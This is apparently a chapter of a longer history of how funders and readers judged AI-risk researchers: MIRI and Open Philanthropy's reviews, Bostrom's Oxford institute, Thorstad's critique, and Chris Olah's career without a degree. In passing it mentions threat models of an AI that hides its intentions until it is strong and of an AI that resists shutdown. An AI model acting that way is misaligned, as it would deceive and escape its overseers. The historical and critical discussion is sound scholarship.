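His complaint about feedback seems more important. He could find no clear goals that the institute had agreed to be measured by, apart from basic ones such as designing a new website. He had read most of Yudkowsky's essays on rationality and enjoyed them, but he compared them to essays on the qualities of a good basketball player, which don't show that their writer can play. He also thought the institute often attributed its critics' disagreement to inferior rationality. An organisation that does this can't learn much from failing to win endorsements, because it blames every refusal on the person who refused. The theft of $118,803 in 2009, about 22% of that year's budget, bothered him too.

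The objection about 100 experts shows that he gave little weight to expert approval alone. Endorsements might help persuade him to fund a team, but he wanted experiments before anyone relied on the team's theory.

### The replies

Luke Muehlhauser, who had become the institute's executive director in November 2011, read a draft of the critique. He said its complaints were generally either correct or ones the institute had failed to answer clearly in writing. In a comment under Karnofsky's post, he listed recent reforms, including a first strategic plan and more peer-reviewed publications due in 2012 than in all earlier years combined. He also recalled that when he took over and phoned the institute's advisors, most of them told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice, so the list of advisors would have misled any donor who was reassured by it.

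In his full reply that July, Muehlhauser largely accepted the complaint about endorsements and said that, as far as he knew, the institute hadn't tried very hard to get them. He thought it more impressive that Russell and Norvig's textbook discussed the work of Yudkowsky and Omohundro. The discussion is good evidence that serious academics had noticed them, but discussing an idea is not the same as recommending that anyone fund the people behind it. He also admitted that the staff had often overestimated their own rationality.

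Yudkowsky had replied in June that making a tool safe would take much the same expertise as making an agent safe, because English phrases like "show the user a plan" hide the hard parts. If the tool reports that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, nobody can confirm this by reading the report. People must either trust the machine or work out how to make it explain itself honestly, and asking for an understandable plan creates new ways for it to go wrong.

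Yudkowsky also objected to Karnofsky treating tools as an obvious idea that the institute had negligently ignored. He pointed out that I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy and Peter Norvig hadn't proposed it as the obvious solution either. He was citing authorities five years after arguing that a good argument screens off authority, but this seems a fair use of them, because whether an idea is obvious to competent people depends partly on whether they thought of it.

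Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky both said the institute had a wider purpose than Karnofsky had supposed, which was to assemble specialists in AI risk who could decide which approach to pursue. Karnofsky answered that a wider mission called for a more impressive team, since donors would have fewer specific results to check. That follows from his general approach, but it meant the institute's best defence against his technical objections made his objection about its people harder to answer.

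### Karnofsky's change of view

Karnofsky had ended his critique by calling work against extinction risks a fairly promising area for philanthropy. In a January 2014 conversation with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky, he said he was interested in global catastrophic risks, a broader category (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014). In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, opened a research competition on safe and beneficial AI, and Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 to it. By 2016 Karnofsky was Open Philanthropy's executive director, and the organization considered AI risk an outstanding cause.

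He had already agreed in 2011 that unfriendly AI could threaten human existence, so his larger change of mind was about how much philanthropy could usefully do about it. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2016 that years of informal conversations with MIRI had contributed to its decision to investigate AI risk and eventually make it a focus area. MIRI had helped interest a large funder in the problem before that funder had any confidence in MIRI's research.

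### Twelve reviewers and $500,000

In 2016 Open Philanthropy arranged a technical review of the kind Karnofsky had lacked in 2011. MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy, favouring work by newer staff at the funder's request. All five belonged to its "agent foundations" research, which studies in the abstract how a reliable reasoner should work. Four dealt with how to assign sensible probabilities to logical statements that would take too much computation to verify.

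Four technical advisers took part, including Amodei and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Open Philanthropy also commissioned seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research and its relevance to safety.

The reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy said its advisers saw the total output as comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind current AI, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy was less sure that the research had little relevance than that it had progressed slowly. Christiano, who had thought about such problems the longest, tended to be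 the most optimistic.

A much better paper examined how software could check a new version of itself before installing it. Gödel's theorems show that a sufficiently general logical system can't prove its own consistency, so a program can't simply certify a successor that reasons exactly as it does. The paper avoids this problem with a tower of systems in which each level can accept proofs from the level below. The tower's height depends on how many extremely large sets one assumes to exist. If the lower system can prove a statement by assuming n such sets, the statement is true provided that n + 1 of them exist.

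Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes the outside reviewer's estimate that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One of the funder's advisers thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but felt "really unexcited about this as safety research". This adviser expected real AI systems to rely mainly on rules of thumb rather than on proving theorems.

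These two opinions are compatible. A specialist in formal logic can say how hard a result was to get, but expertise in logic gives no special insight into whether future AI will need that result. The advisers had thought more about that question, but one of them admitted to being poorly qualified to judge the paper's technical quality. Open Philanthropy needed both kinds of judgment and had trouble finding anyone who could clearly provide both.

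*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016) is a reply by MIRI's executive director. One outside reviewer, who warned that he or she hadn't read the papers carefully, had called one paper's authors "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities". Soares replied that MIRI deliberately looked for questions that didn't suit the field's established methods, and that such problems were often "an awkward fit for academia". He agreed with another reviewer that one of the papers wasn't very impressive alone, but he thought it was interesting in combination with a second. One gave a way to keep probabilities consistent with logic, the other gave a way to learn from patterns such as the digits of pi, and trying to combine them had led to a much better result called logical induction.

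MIRI had also predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made real progress. If this is right, the poor reviews are weak evidence against MIRI. A group making no progress could say the same, though. Making the prediction beforehand counts in MIRI's favour, but a funder still needs another way to tell whether a group is making progress.

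Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years and recommended a grant of $500,000 instead. Its reasons for giving anything included its own uncertainty, MIRI's early work in explaining the problem, and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. It chose the amount partly for what it would signal, and considered it similar to what it expected to give strong academic grantees, though not the very strongest. MIRI (2016) announced it as the largest grant it had received.

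### One researcher's opinion

A year later, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety. At least one of the funder's close advisers considered the researcher outstanding, as did the machine-learning community generally. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of comparable standing who was as excited about MIRI's research.

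Open Philanthropy had reasons for the grant beyond one famous researcher's support. It wrote that it wouldn't generally make such a grant to any laboratory on that basis alone, and that it already valued MIRI's thoughtfulness and distinctive perspective. It had also made more AI grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an outsized endorsement of MIRI. The researcher had also reviewed a result that no outside reviewer had assessed in 2016, because MIRI hadn't yet written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential.

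Still, its advisers' opinions on balance left Open Philanthropy sceptical, and finding one enthusiast is easier than finding general agreement. As a hypothetical example, if a funder asks ten respected researchers, and each independently has a 5% chance of being very excited by unimportant work, the chance that at least one will be very excited is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The review is better evidence for Open Philanthropy's modest conclusion that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, which may be enough for a funder willing to back long shots.

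### When asking for an endorsement is circular

An endorsement helps a funder most when the endorser has examined the work, has the skill to judge it and would have said so if it were poor. The 2017 review seems to meet these conditions. Tallinn's support met them only partly, and the advisors nobody had consulted didn't meet them at all. Outsiders can rarely tell from a name on an advisory board or a book jacket how closely that person examined the work.

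Asking for endorsements becomes circular if the experts are also waiting for endorsements. A professor may reasonably decide not to study an unusual organisation because it lacks academic supporters, which leaves the next professor with the same reason not to study it. Karnofsky partly recognised this in 2011, when he said the institute's arguments might lack knockdown answers because the people best placed to give them were ignoring it. But he still counted the lack of endorsements against it a year later. Paying people to read the papers, as Open Philanthropy did in 2016, avoids this problem, but it is expensive and most donors can't do it.

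Choosing the endorser can be circular as well. Logicians' praise for MIRI's work matters much more if future AI will reason in ways that formal logic describes. A funder therefore has to take some view on how future AI will reason before it knows whose opinion to ask for, and MIRI and Open Philanthropy's advisers disagreed about that too.

Karnofsky's demand for a successful product avoids both problems, since customers don't care who else has endorsed a translation program. Tallinn objected that this was like asking people searching for a cure for a terminal disease to make sure the cure had some other use. He had a point, because a good translation program would have shown that the team could build AI but not that it could make AI safe. But it would have answered Karnofsky's doubt about whether the team could build anything at all.

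Grants also act as endorsements. Open Philanthropy knew this and worried about what its own grants would signal. A donor who gave to MIRI after 2017 because Open Philanthropy had done so was relying in part on a researcher the grant page didn't name. Open Philanthropy had itself trusted that researcher partly on an adviser's word.

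## Nick Bostrom and the Oxford affiliation, 2005 to 2024

Open Philanthropy also funded the Future of Humanity Institute, a second group worried about AI, which had the academic standing that MIRI lacked. The institute was part of Oxford University's Faculty of Philosophy, and Nick Bostrom directed it from its founding in 2005 until it closed in April 2024. He and Yudkowsky made many of the same claims about AI, and Oxford University Press published both of them. Their work therefore allows an unusually close comparison of how people received the same argument from each man.

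### The institute

In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, gave Oxford over £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part funded Bostrom and a few researchers for three years, as Tom Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024). Bostrom had studied philosophy, mathematics, logic and artificial intelligence for his first degree, then philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience as a postgraduate. He looked for colleagues who could work on questions with no established method.

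Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's first hires, wrote the institute's own history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). He recalls that at first there were only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and that they felt strong pressure to write papers other academics would recognise. Much of this early work was on the ethics of human enhancement. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books. It also started the group blog Overcoming Bias, from which LessWrong grew. AI became a main subject only around 2011.

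From 2005 to 2016, about 60% of the institute's funding came from Martin's school at Oxford, 20% from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20% from private donors. Open Philanthropy granted £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, together more than three times what those earlier funders had given. According to Sandberg, the donation behind the 2018 grant was the largest in the faculty's history at the time. The institute had about 40 staff just before the pandemic.

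### The 2008 chapter and the 2014 book

*Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković, includes a 38-page chapter by Yudkowsky (2008), *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*. Bostrom started his own book on existential risk in 2009. Its chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014).

A draft by Yudkowsky (2006) already contained several claims that Bostrom's book would make:

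| Shared claim | 2008 chapter | 2014 book |
|---|---|---|
| Human intelligence covers a narrow range | The distance from village idiot to Einstein is a small dot on the scale from amoeba to human | A superintelligence would differ from both men as they differ from a mouse |
| Minds can differ enormously | Two AI designs may be less alike than a person and a petunia | Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal |
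| AI is unlike other technologies | Skyscrapers never start doing their own engineering, but AI might | Superintelligence might emerge within minutes, hours or days |
| People may wrongly believe an AI is safe | Its builders expect friendliness without understanding what would produce it | It cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong |

Ben Goertzel, an AI developer with a doctorate, knew both Bostrom and Yudkowsky and compared them in a long review, *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015). He concluded that Yudkowsky had already stated every big idea in Bostrom's book. He thought Bostrom had taken arguments that others had made casually and worked them out with the care of analytic philosophy, as the philosopher David Chalmers had done in 2010 for the idea of a technological singularity.

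Goertzel admitted that he was oversimplifying, and he does understate Bostrom's contribution. In a paper from the late 1990s, Bostrom had estimated when computers would be powerful enough for human-level AI, so he hadn't come to the subject through Yudkowsky's chapter. The book also precisely states claims that Yudkowsky had made with metaphors. It compares designs that only answer questions with designs that act on their own, and separates what is good for people alive now, who might want AI quickly, from what is good for humanity over the long run.

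Bostrom openly credited Yudkowsky. His 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, quotes Yudkowsky at length, and the book's seventh chapter has the same title. The book also discusses coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal which it attributes to Yudkowsky, in which an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

The book became a New York Times bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it publicly, and Sam Altman, who had just taken charge of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk. The New Yorker profiled Bostrom, and in October 2015 he briefed a United Nations committee. Yudkowsky's chapter attracted much less attention, but it did reach academics. Russell and Norvig discussed it in their textbook, and *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in an academic volume published by Springer, opens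 with the same sentences as Yudkowsky's.

### What could explain the difference

Both works had the same publisher, so its name can't explain much of the difference in their fame. Yudkowsky also had Bostrom as an editor, but neither advantage made his chapter famous.

Peer review is a more plausible difference. Yudkowsky emailed his chapter to transhumanist and AI mailing lists in June 2006 (*Two draft papers*) and said there was still time to correct any gross mistakes. He later thanked Bostrom, Hanson, Goertzel and others for their comments. Bostrom discussed his manuscript with a study group at the institute and circulated an early version at a conference in January 2011. He had also published the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses in the journal *Minds and Machines*. The book's core claims probably received more scrutiny than the chapter's, but it seems unlikely that Musk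 or Altman was responding to that.

Length and prose probably mattered more. A chapter in an edited volume rarely becomes a bestseller, whoever writes it. Goertzel thought that Yudkowsky generally wrote for young enthusiasts who wanted to feel like members of an exclusive club, while Bostrom wrote for the "sober, buttoned-down grown-up world". Yudkowsky opens by warning that people think they understand AI when they don't. Bostrom writes in his preface, "Many of the points made in this book are probably wrong" (quoted in the blog post *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence*, 2016). Both warn against overconfidence, but Bostrom applies the warning to himself, which may make a sceptic more willing to read on.

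Goertzel also criticized this style, writing that Bostrom avoided any statement that critics could definitively prove wrong while leaving little doubt about what he believed. The book's claim that a "broad spectrum" of intelligent agents will probably pursue aims such as survival and resources could mean 90% of them or 1%. One chapter is titled "Is the default outcome doom?", but Goertzel thought its arguments showed only that doom was possible. Readers who take careful wording as a sign of a balanced case could end up more worried than the argument justifies.

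Bostrom was also lucky in his timing. Hibbard (2010), in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, quotes a 2009 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that suggested telling people about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". Goertzel says that by 2015, people who heard he was trying to build human-level AI were as likely to ask whether Google had already done it as to tell him it was impossible. Famous readers then brought in more readers, although they praised the book partly because of its other advantages.

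The effect of Oxford's name is the hardest to isolate. Oxford University Press introduced Bostrom as a professor and founding director, and British tabloids ran headlines about an "Oxford boffin" and an "Oxford prof". His academic title didn't impress everyone. An engineer who reviewed the book on the website Fourmilab wrote that he usually had little use for philosophers and their "long gassy prose devoid of specifics". As an example, he cited the idea of asking an AI to choose the goals we would ask for if we were as intelligent as it is. That idea is very close to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, so the engineer was blaming philosophers for an idea that came from Yudkowsky.

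Oxford also gave Bostrom colleagues to argue with and about five years to write without having to teach. Some readers may have preferred the book to the chapter simply because it was more thorough. The book probably succeeded mostly because of its timing, length and prose, and partly because of the university's name. But the two publications differ in too many ways to show how much the name mattered. Experiments that change only the university's name are better suited to that question.

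### Whether the institute earned its standing

The Oxford affiliation gave outsiders some information about the institute's researchers, because they had passed a selection process that Yudkowsky never faced and would have had little chance of passing without a degree. Academics from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels, and Sandberg complains that the university's rules made it practically impossible to hire anyone without a conventional academic background. He thinks this kept out good people and advises any successor to avoid "credentialist constraints".

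They also published work that other academics could criticise, and one serious challenge to Bostrom's view came from a colleague, the engineer Eric Drexler. In a 2019 report, Drexler argued that people could get many of the benefits of superintelligence from a collection of specialised services, without building a single agent that pursues goals. His argument resembles Karnofsky's objection about tools, which MIRI's staff had debated seven years earlier.

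Several of the institute's researchers later did practical work on AI. Ough names Jan Leike, who went on to help create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method used to train today's major language models. The institute funded doctoral students and ran a two-year programme for young researchers. Eight of its staff gave evidence or presentations to the British parliament, and in 2021 the prime minister, Boris Johnson, quoted a book by its philosopher Toby Ord at the United Nations. This official attention is weaker evidence of quality than the publications, because officials may also be impressed by a university's name.

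Oxford arguably also lent the institute more legitimacy than it had earned. Much of the institute's money came from donors who already took AI risk seriously. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, Open Philanthropy had granted it over $20 million by July 2022. Such donors could make concern about AI look more widespread at Oxford than it was, by paying for more people there to work on it. But the institute also won money from more conventional funders, including a €2 million grant from the European Research Council for work on decisions under uncertainty.

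Because donations freed the researchers from chasing academic grants, they felt less pressure to publish in journals. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers* include many reports that the institute issued itself, such as Drexler's. These reports can be excellent, but readers who see Oxford on the cover may assume that independent referees have checked them.

Many of the early journal papers that established the institute were about human enhancement, and Sandberg says that its members sometimes did less relevant research to pay the bills and fit in. That work showed they could meet academic standards, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they were right about AI.

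Oxford's own philosophers may not have thought highly of the institute either. An academic from another department told Ough that they "didn't have much regard for it". This is one person's impression, but it suggests that people would have been wrong to assume from the phrase "Oxford philosopher" that the faculty supported Bostrom. In a 2018 poem about the institute, Bostrom himself wrote that "our unusual proclivities / are shielded from ridicule" at Oxford.

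### Thorstad's test of the argument

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad examined the content of the argument. He wrote it as a working paper for the Global Priorities Institute, another research group in the same Oxford faculty, so both sides of the dispute had Oxford affiliations. He later published it in the journal *Philosophical Studies*.

Thorstad disputes the claim that AI systems will improve themselves so quickly that within years or months they become many times more intelligent than any human. According to Riley Harris's summary of the paper, Thorstad considers this unlikely without much stronger evidence. Thorstad argues that good ideas get harder to find, one slow component can hold up a whole system, and physical and financial limits eventually slow improvement. Better hardware also brings less than proportionate gains. The number of transistors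 in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but nobody would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

He also thinks Bostrom's positive case is weak. Many of Bostrom's examples only describe rapid improvement without showing that it will happen. A more promising argument starts from the history of hardware. Suppose designers, with constant effort, double a machine's capacity every 18 months. If the machine then takes over the design work, and each doubling also doubles its working speed, the next doubling takes 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and so on. Including the first 18 months, any number of doublings takes no more than 36 months in total. Yudkowsky had used the same kind of series in a 1996 essay, starting from two years.

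Thorstad replies that designers' effort was never constant. By one leading estimate, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, so companies kept up the pace only by spending far more on research. The book's assumption of constant effort is a mistake, and praise from Gates and Musk did not help readers notice it.

In a rough calculation with one doubling every two years, capacity doubled about 21.5 times in that period, so each doubling took about 14% more effort than the one before (1.144^21.5 ≈ 18). If a machine with twice the capacity does twice as much research, each doubling still takes only about 57% as long as the last (1.144/2). The series then adds up to about 2.3 times the first doubling time instead of twice, so correcting the mistake delays the explosion only slightly. The explosion fails to happen only if doubling the capacity raises research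 output by less than about 14%.

Thorstad's point about hardware and intelligence is therefore more important than his point about effort. There were about 25 doublings between 1972 and 2022, and a 14% gain from each would compound to a roughly 29-fold improvement. It is easy to deny that computers became 33 million times better at the relevant kind of thinking, but much harder to say whether they became 29 times better, because there is no agreed unit for it. This simple model leaves out bottlenecks and software improvements, so it can't show that an explosion will happen. But it does suggest that Thorstad has shown that Bostrom's evidence is thin, not that his conclusion is false.

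Some replies under Harris's summary make a similar point. One commenter argued that standard models of economic growth predict accelerating growth even when ideas get harder to find, provided that AI can replace most human labour and people can turn output into more AI workers. Someone defending the paper answered that it never treats diminishing returns as decisive. The paper lists them as one of five reasons for doubt that a strong positive argument would have to overcome. Another commenter asked what evidence, short of the event itself, Thorstad would accept.

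The defender then said that the first commenter's institute should either publish in leading economics journals, which would probably mean hiring people with doctorates in economics, or "defer to the literature". Another participant doubted that economists had taken the idea seriously and suspected that they would reject it as crazy. If so, the literature is a poor guide on this question, but the participant was only guessing and thought that talking to some economists would be a good start.

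Thorstad's objections apply to Yudkowsky as much as to Bostrom, and Harris names both. Much of the wider argument is unaffected by these objections, since ordinary research might produce machines that surpass people without any sudden jump.

### The email and the closure

Relations between the institute and the faculty were bad by 2020, when the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. Staff complained that receiving one small grant, which the funder and the university had already approved, took 308 emails. The university objected to staff using Gmail, travelling without risk assessments and forgetting to cancel a guest's SIM card. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty's "currency" was peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while the institute's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". Sandberg admits that the institute invested too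 little in university politics.

In January 2023 Bostrom learned that Émile P. Torres, a longtermist turned critic, had found an email he sent to a transhumanist mailing list in 1996. (Longtermists hold that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority.) In the email Bostrom wrote that he believed black people were "more stupid than whites" and that most people would hear this as hatred, which he illustrated with a racial slur. He published the email himself with an apology. He called the email disgusting and attributed some differences in cognitive skills to unequal access to education, nutrition and healthcare, but said that whether genes also contribute was outside his expertise. Some of his colleagues disapproved of the apology.

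Torres and other critics took the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics motivated longtermism. This argument about longtermism's origins can't show whether a capable AI would resist shutdown. It has more force for anyone who relied on Bostrom's judgment about what kind of future is worth protecting, because they had to trust his values.

The university suspended Bostrom while it investigated. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and that it accepted his apology as sincere, and he returned to work. A few months later the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

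In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. The university said publicly only that it regularly considers the best structures for research, and recognised the institute's "important contribution to this emerging field". According to Bostrom, the university told him that it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute and that the email had nothing to do with the decision. The timing partly supports the claim about the email, since the freeze began more than two years before the email surfaced. The email could still have lost the institute goodwill it needed. Neither side said that the university had found the AI research poor, so the closure is little evidence of whether the argument is sound.

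News coverage shows how a famous supporter can become a liability. The Oxford Times opened its report by identifying the institute by its funding from Musk, and 404 Media also mentioned Musk early. Bostrom lost his Oxford post but kept some of his standing as a thinker. He published a book, *Deep Utopia*, in 2024, and academic work on AI risk still cites him as a leading figure.

The ideas had spread well beyond the institute by then. The institute's AI governance team had left Oxford in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI, partly to escape the faculty's restrictions. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had started at Cambridge in 2012, with a former administrator of Bostrom's institute as its first executive director. Burden and colleagues (2023) traced the field's history from Alan Turing's speculations to an academic discipline. After the closure, Ord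 continued his work at the Oxford Martin School, and Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research.

By 2026 philosophers elsewhere were publishing on the subject in ordinary journals. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, which appeared in *Ethics and Information Technology* and is listed among Utrecht University's research, reconstructs three common objections, including the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2026) think such scepticism has had little rigorous academic treatment, and they name Bostrom among the prominent scholars who take the risk seriously. Carina Prunkl, one of the paper's authors, also co-wrote a 2021 paper that Sandberg counts among the Oxford institute's contributions.

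## Researchers without degrees in AI safety

AI companies have been more flexible than Oxford about hiring people without a conventional academic background. Chris Olah, who co-founded Anthropic and leads its interpretability research (the study of how neural networks work internally), has no degree. His career shows that someone can do important AI research without one, though the lack of a degree may still be relevant when judging a researcher.

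### Who lacks what

People who seem to lack credentials may have no degree at all, a degree in another field, or every degree except a doctorate.

Neither Olah nor Yudkowsky has a degree. Olah has mentioned Alec Radford, who led the research behind OpenAI's first GPT language models, as another researcher without the usual credentials. But in 80,000 Hours' 2021 podcast interview, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he said only that he thought Radford had no PhD and wasn't sure whether Radford had an undergraduate degree. Olah was unsure even though the two had worked at the same company, so outsiders' lists of famous dropouts deserve some caution.

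Ryan Kidd runs MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. According to MATS, he completed a doctorate in physics at the University of Queensland, so although he may be self-taught in AI, he spent years learning to do research. His main contribution has been to expand the programme, which he says has doubled in size every year.

Daniel Ziegler and Catherine Olsson took jobs in AI without finishing their PhDs, though universities had already selected both for research training. According to 80,000 Hours, Ziegler left a PhD in machine learning at Stanford, prepared for about six weeks for an interview at OpenAI and got the job. He later led an early study on training language models from human preferences. Olsson left a PhD in computational neuroscience and became a research engineer at Google Brain, which was then one of Google's AI research groups.

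Of these cases, only Olah's clearly bears on whether someone can do without a university education. Ziegler's and Olsson's show that people can skip its last stage, and Kidd's shows that they can change fields.

### How Olah became a researcher

Olah studied mathematics at the University of Toronto for about a year, according to *Who is Chris Olah?* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He left and took a year off to attend the trial of a man he knew from a community workshop. Police had raided the man's home around the time of the G20 summit in Toronto and mistaken the chemicals in a hobby laboratory for explosives. The man was acquitted on all charges.

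In the quiet months he worked on 3D printers. In 2012 he won a Thiel Fellowship, which gave him $100,000 to pursue his own projects instead of going to university. He told 80,000 Hours that the money had mattered less than the approval that came with it, because adults who had opposed his plans "totally came around" once he had the fellowship.

Michael Nielsen, whom Olah knew in Toronto, was writing a textbook on neural networks and running a seminar to practise for it. Olah attended, switched from 3D printers to machine learning, and says Nielsen treated him like one of his graduate students for six months or a year. He then began writing to laboratories and giving talks on his own results. He spent about a week on an email to Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher who was looking for doctoral students. He got a place but turned it down. After he gave a talk at Google, Jeff Dean offered him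 an internship at Google Brain, which lasted two years.

Google Brain had about 30 people then, and very few researchers anywhere were trying to explain what neural networks had learned. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers until it does a task well, but nobody writes the resulting procedure, and it is hard to work out from those numbers. In 2015 Olah's colleague Alex Mordvintsev found a way to examine what a network had learned. He kept the network fixed and repeatedly altered the input image to make the neurons in a chosen layer fire more strongly, until the image filled with whatever those neurons responded to. This technique became DeepDream, famous for its hallucinatory pictures of dog-like slugs.

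Olah dropped his other projects to work on it and was second author of the article that introduced it. The team also applied the method to individual object categories and found that the network recognised a barbell partly by the arm attached to it. An accuracy test might never reveal this, since most photographs of barbells may well include an arm.

Olah later said that he and his collaborators hadn't really understood what they had found with DeepDream. He compared it to a distorted piece of glass that happens to enlarge things, before anyone has made a microscope. He and others then developed clearer images of what individual parts of a network detect. From 2018 to 2020 he led OpenAI's interpretability team, which looked for "circuits", structured groups of neurons whose workings people can interpret. His team also studied CLIP, a model that connects text with images, and found neurons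 that responded to Spider-Man in a photograph, a drawing or text.

He helped found *Distill*, an academic journal for unusually clear explanations of research. Its purpose was to reduce what he calls "research debt", the burden on newcomers to a field whose ideas are badly explained. He thinks people often take the difficulty of reaching the research frontier as a sign of a field's depth, when some of that difficulty only reflects poor explanations and bad notation. If he is right, clearer writing would make it easier to learn a subject outside a university. He also made his name by explaining research clearly. He says he wasn't exceptional at drawing or at machine learning, but for a while he may have been the best person in the world at combining them.

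In 2020 Olah was one of seven employees who left OpenAI over safety concerns and then founded Anthropic. His work there still aims to identify which groups of artificial neurons do what. In 2025 he co-wrote an Anthropic study that traced some of the steps inside one of its Claude models. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model represented Texas internally as a step toward the answer, Austin. In May 2026 he spoke at the Vatican beside Pope Leo XIV, at the presentation of the pope's encyclical on AI.

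### What took the place of the degree

Olah got much of what a doctorate would have given him. He had a mentor who treated him like a student, two years as an intern in an excellent research group, co-authors, and senior people who could vouch for him. Doctoral students who met him called him "Dr. Olah". His career is therefore good evidence that people can get research training outside a degree programme, but weak evidence that they can do without the training.

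Toronto had also admitted him and Bengio had offered him a place, so his lack of a degree is weak evidence about whether he could have earned one. It would count more against someone who had applied to many programmes and been rejected by all.

Olah said that most institutions in machine learning care mainly about impressive results. One university encouraged him to apply for a professorship, which surprised him. Judging researchers by their results seems sensible in a field where other people can run the code. But Olah said he would be nervous about a doctor without a medical degree. A patient can't easily test a surgeon beforehand, and a mistake may be impossible to undo.

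Substitutes for a degree differ in quality. Working code shows that someone can build a system, though they may still misunderstand what it does. A result that independent researchers have reproduced is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on the word of the person who announced it. Publication alone is less reliable. Olah described an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which two panels reviewed the same papers, and a paper that one panel accepted had only about a 50% chance of being accepted by the other.

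Co-authorship shows that capable people chose to work with someone, but outsiders often can't tell who did what. When an interviewer listed TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, among Olah's achievements, Olah said his role in it was very minor. Mordvintsev, not Olah, made the original DeepDream discovery. Someone reading only a list of projects could easily give Olah too much credit for both.

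A job at a laboratory is less direct evidence of a researcher's ability than the work itself, because it shows an employer's judgment but not the basis for it. Outsiders may reasonably rely on it, but they are then trusting an institution, much as they do when they trust a degree. By 2016 Olah was well enough regarded that Open Philanthropy used him as one of the four technical advisers in its review of MIRI, so at least one of the people assessing MIRI's unconventional researchers had no degree himself.

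MATS has become something like a credential. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd said MATS tries to give its fellows credibility through selective admission, a reference from a senior researcher and a finished paper. In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, almost as many people said the programme had helped by strengthening their résumés (30) as by improving their skills (32), even though those who chose to answer were probably the more successful ones.

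### Education in the field

Figures from MATS and Anthropic suggest that many people in AI safety have no doctorate, but very few have had no higher education.

| Group | Has a doctorate | Other education |
|---|---|---|
| MATS cohort of 63, winter 2023–24 | 10% | 17% had a master's as their highest degree; 48% were studying for a degree |
| MATS alumni surveyed in 2024 | 20% | Highest degree was a bachelor's for 40% and a master's for 40% |
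| MATS fellows, as Kidd described them in 2026 | About 15% | 20% had no bachelor's degree |
| Anthropic's technical staff | About half | Some never went to college |

The first two rows come from MATS reports on the cohort and on its alumni. Neither MATS nor Anthropic represents the whole field. MATS mostly trains people who are still entering it, so some of them will go on to a doctorate.

Kidd explained that most of the 20% without a bachelor's degree were undergraduates, so the figure could easily mislead. People who never attended college are much rarer. They make up about 2% of applicants in each of four successive cohorts, according to *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, part of an unsigned 2026 analysis of MATS application data. The analysis needs careful reading because its written conclusions sometimes don't match its tables.

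Anthropic says on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, that it cares about "what you can do, not where you learned to do it". For full-time jobs, though, it asks for at least a bachelor's degree in a related field "or equivalent experience". Its fellowship for new safety researchers requires no doctorate, publications or earlier work in machine learning, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026). The main technical requirement is strong programming. Anthropic reports that more than 35% of past fellows later joined the company full-time.

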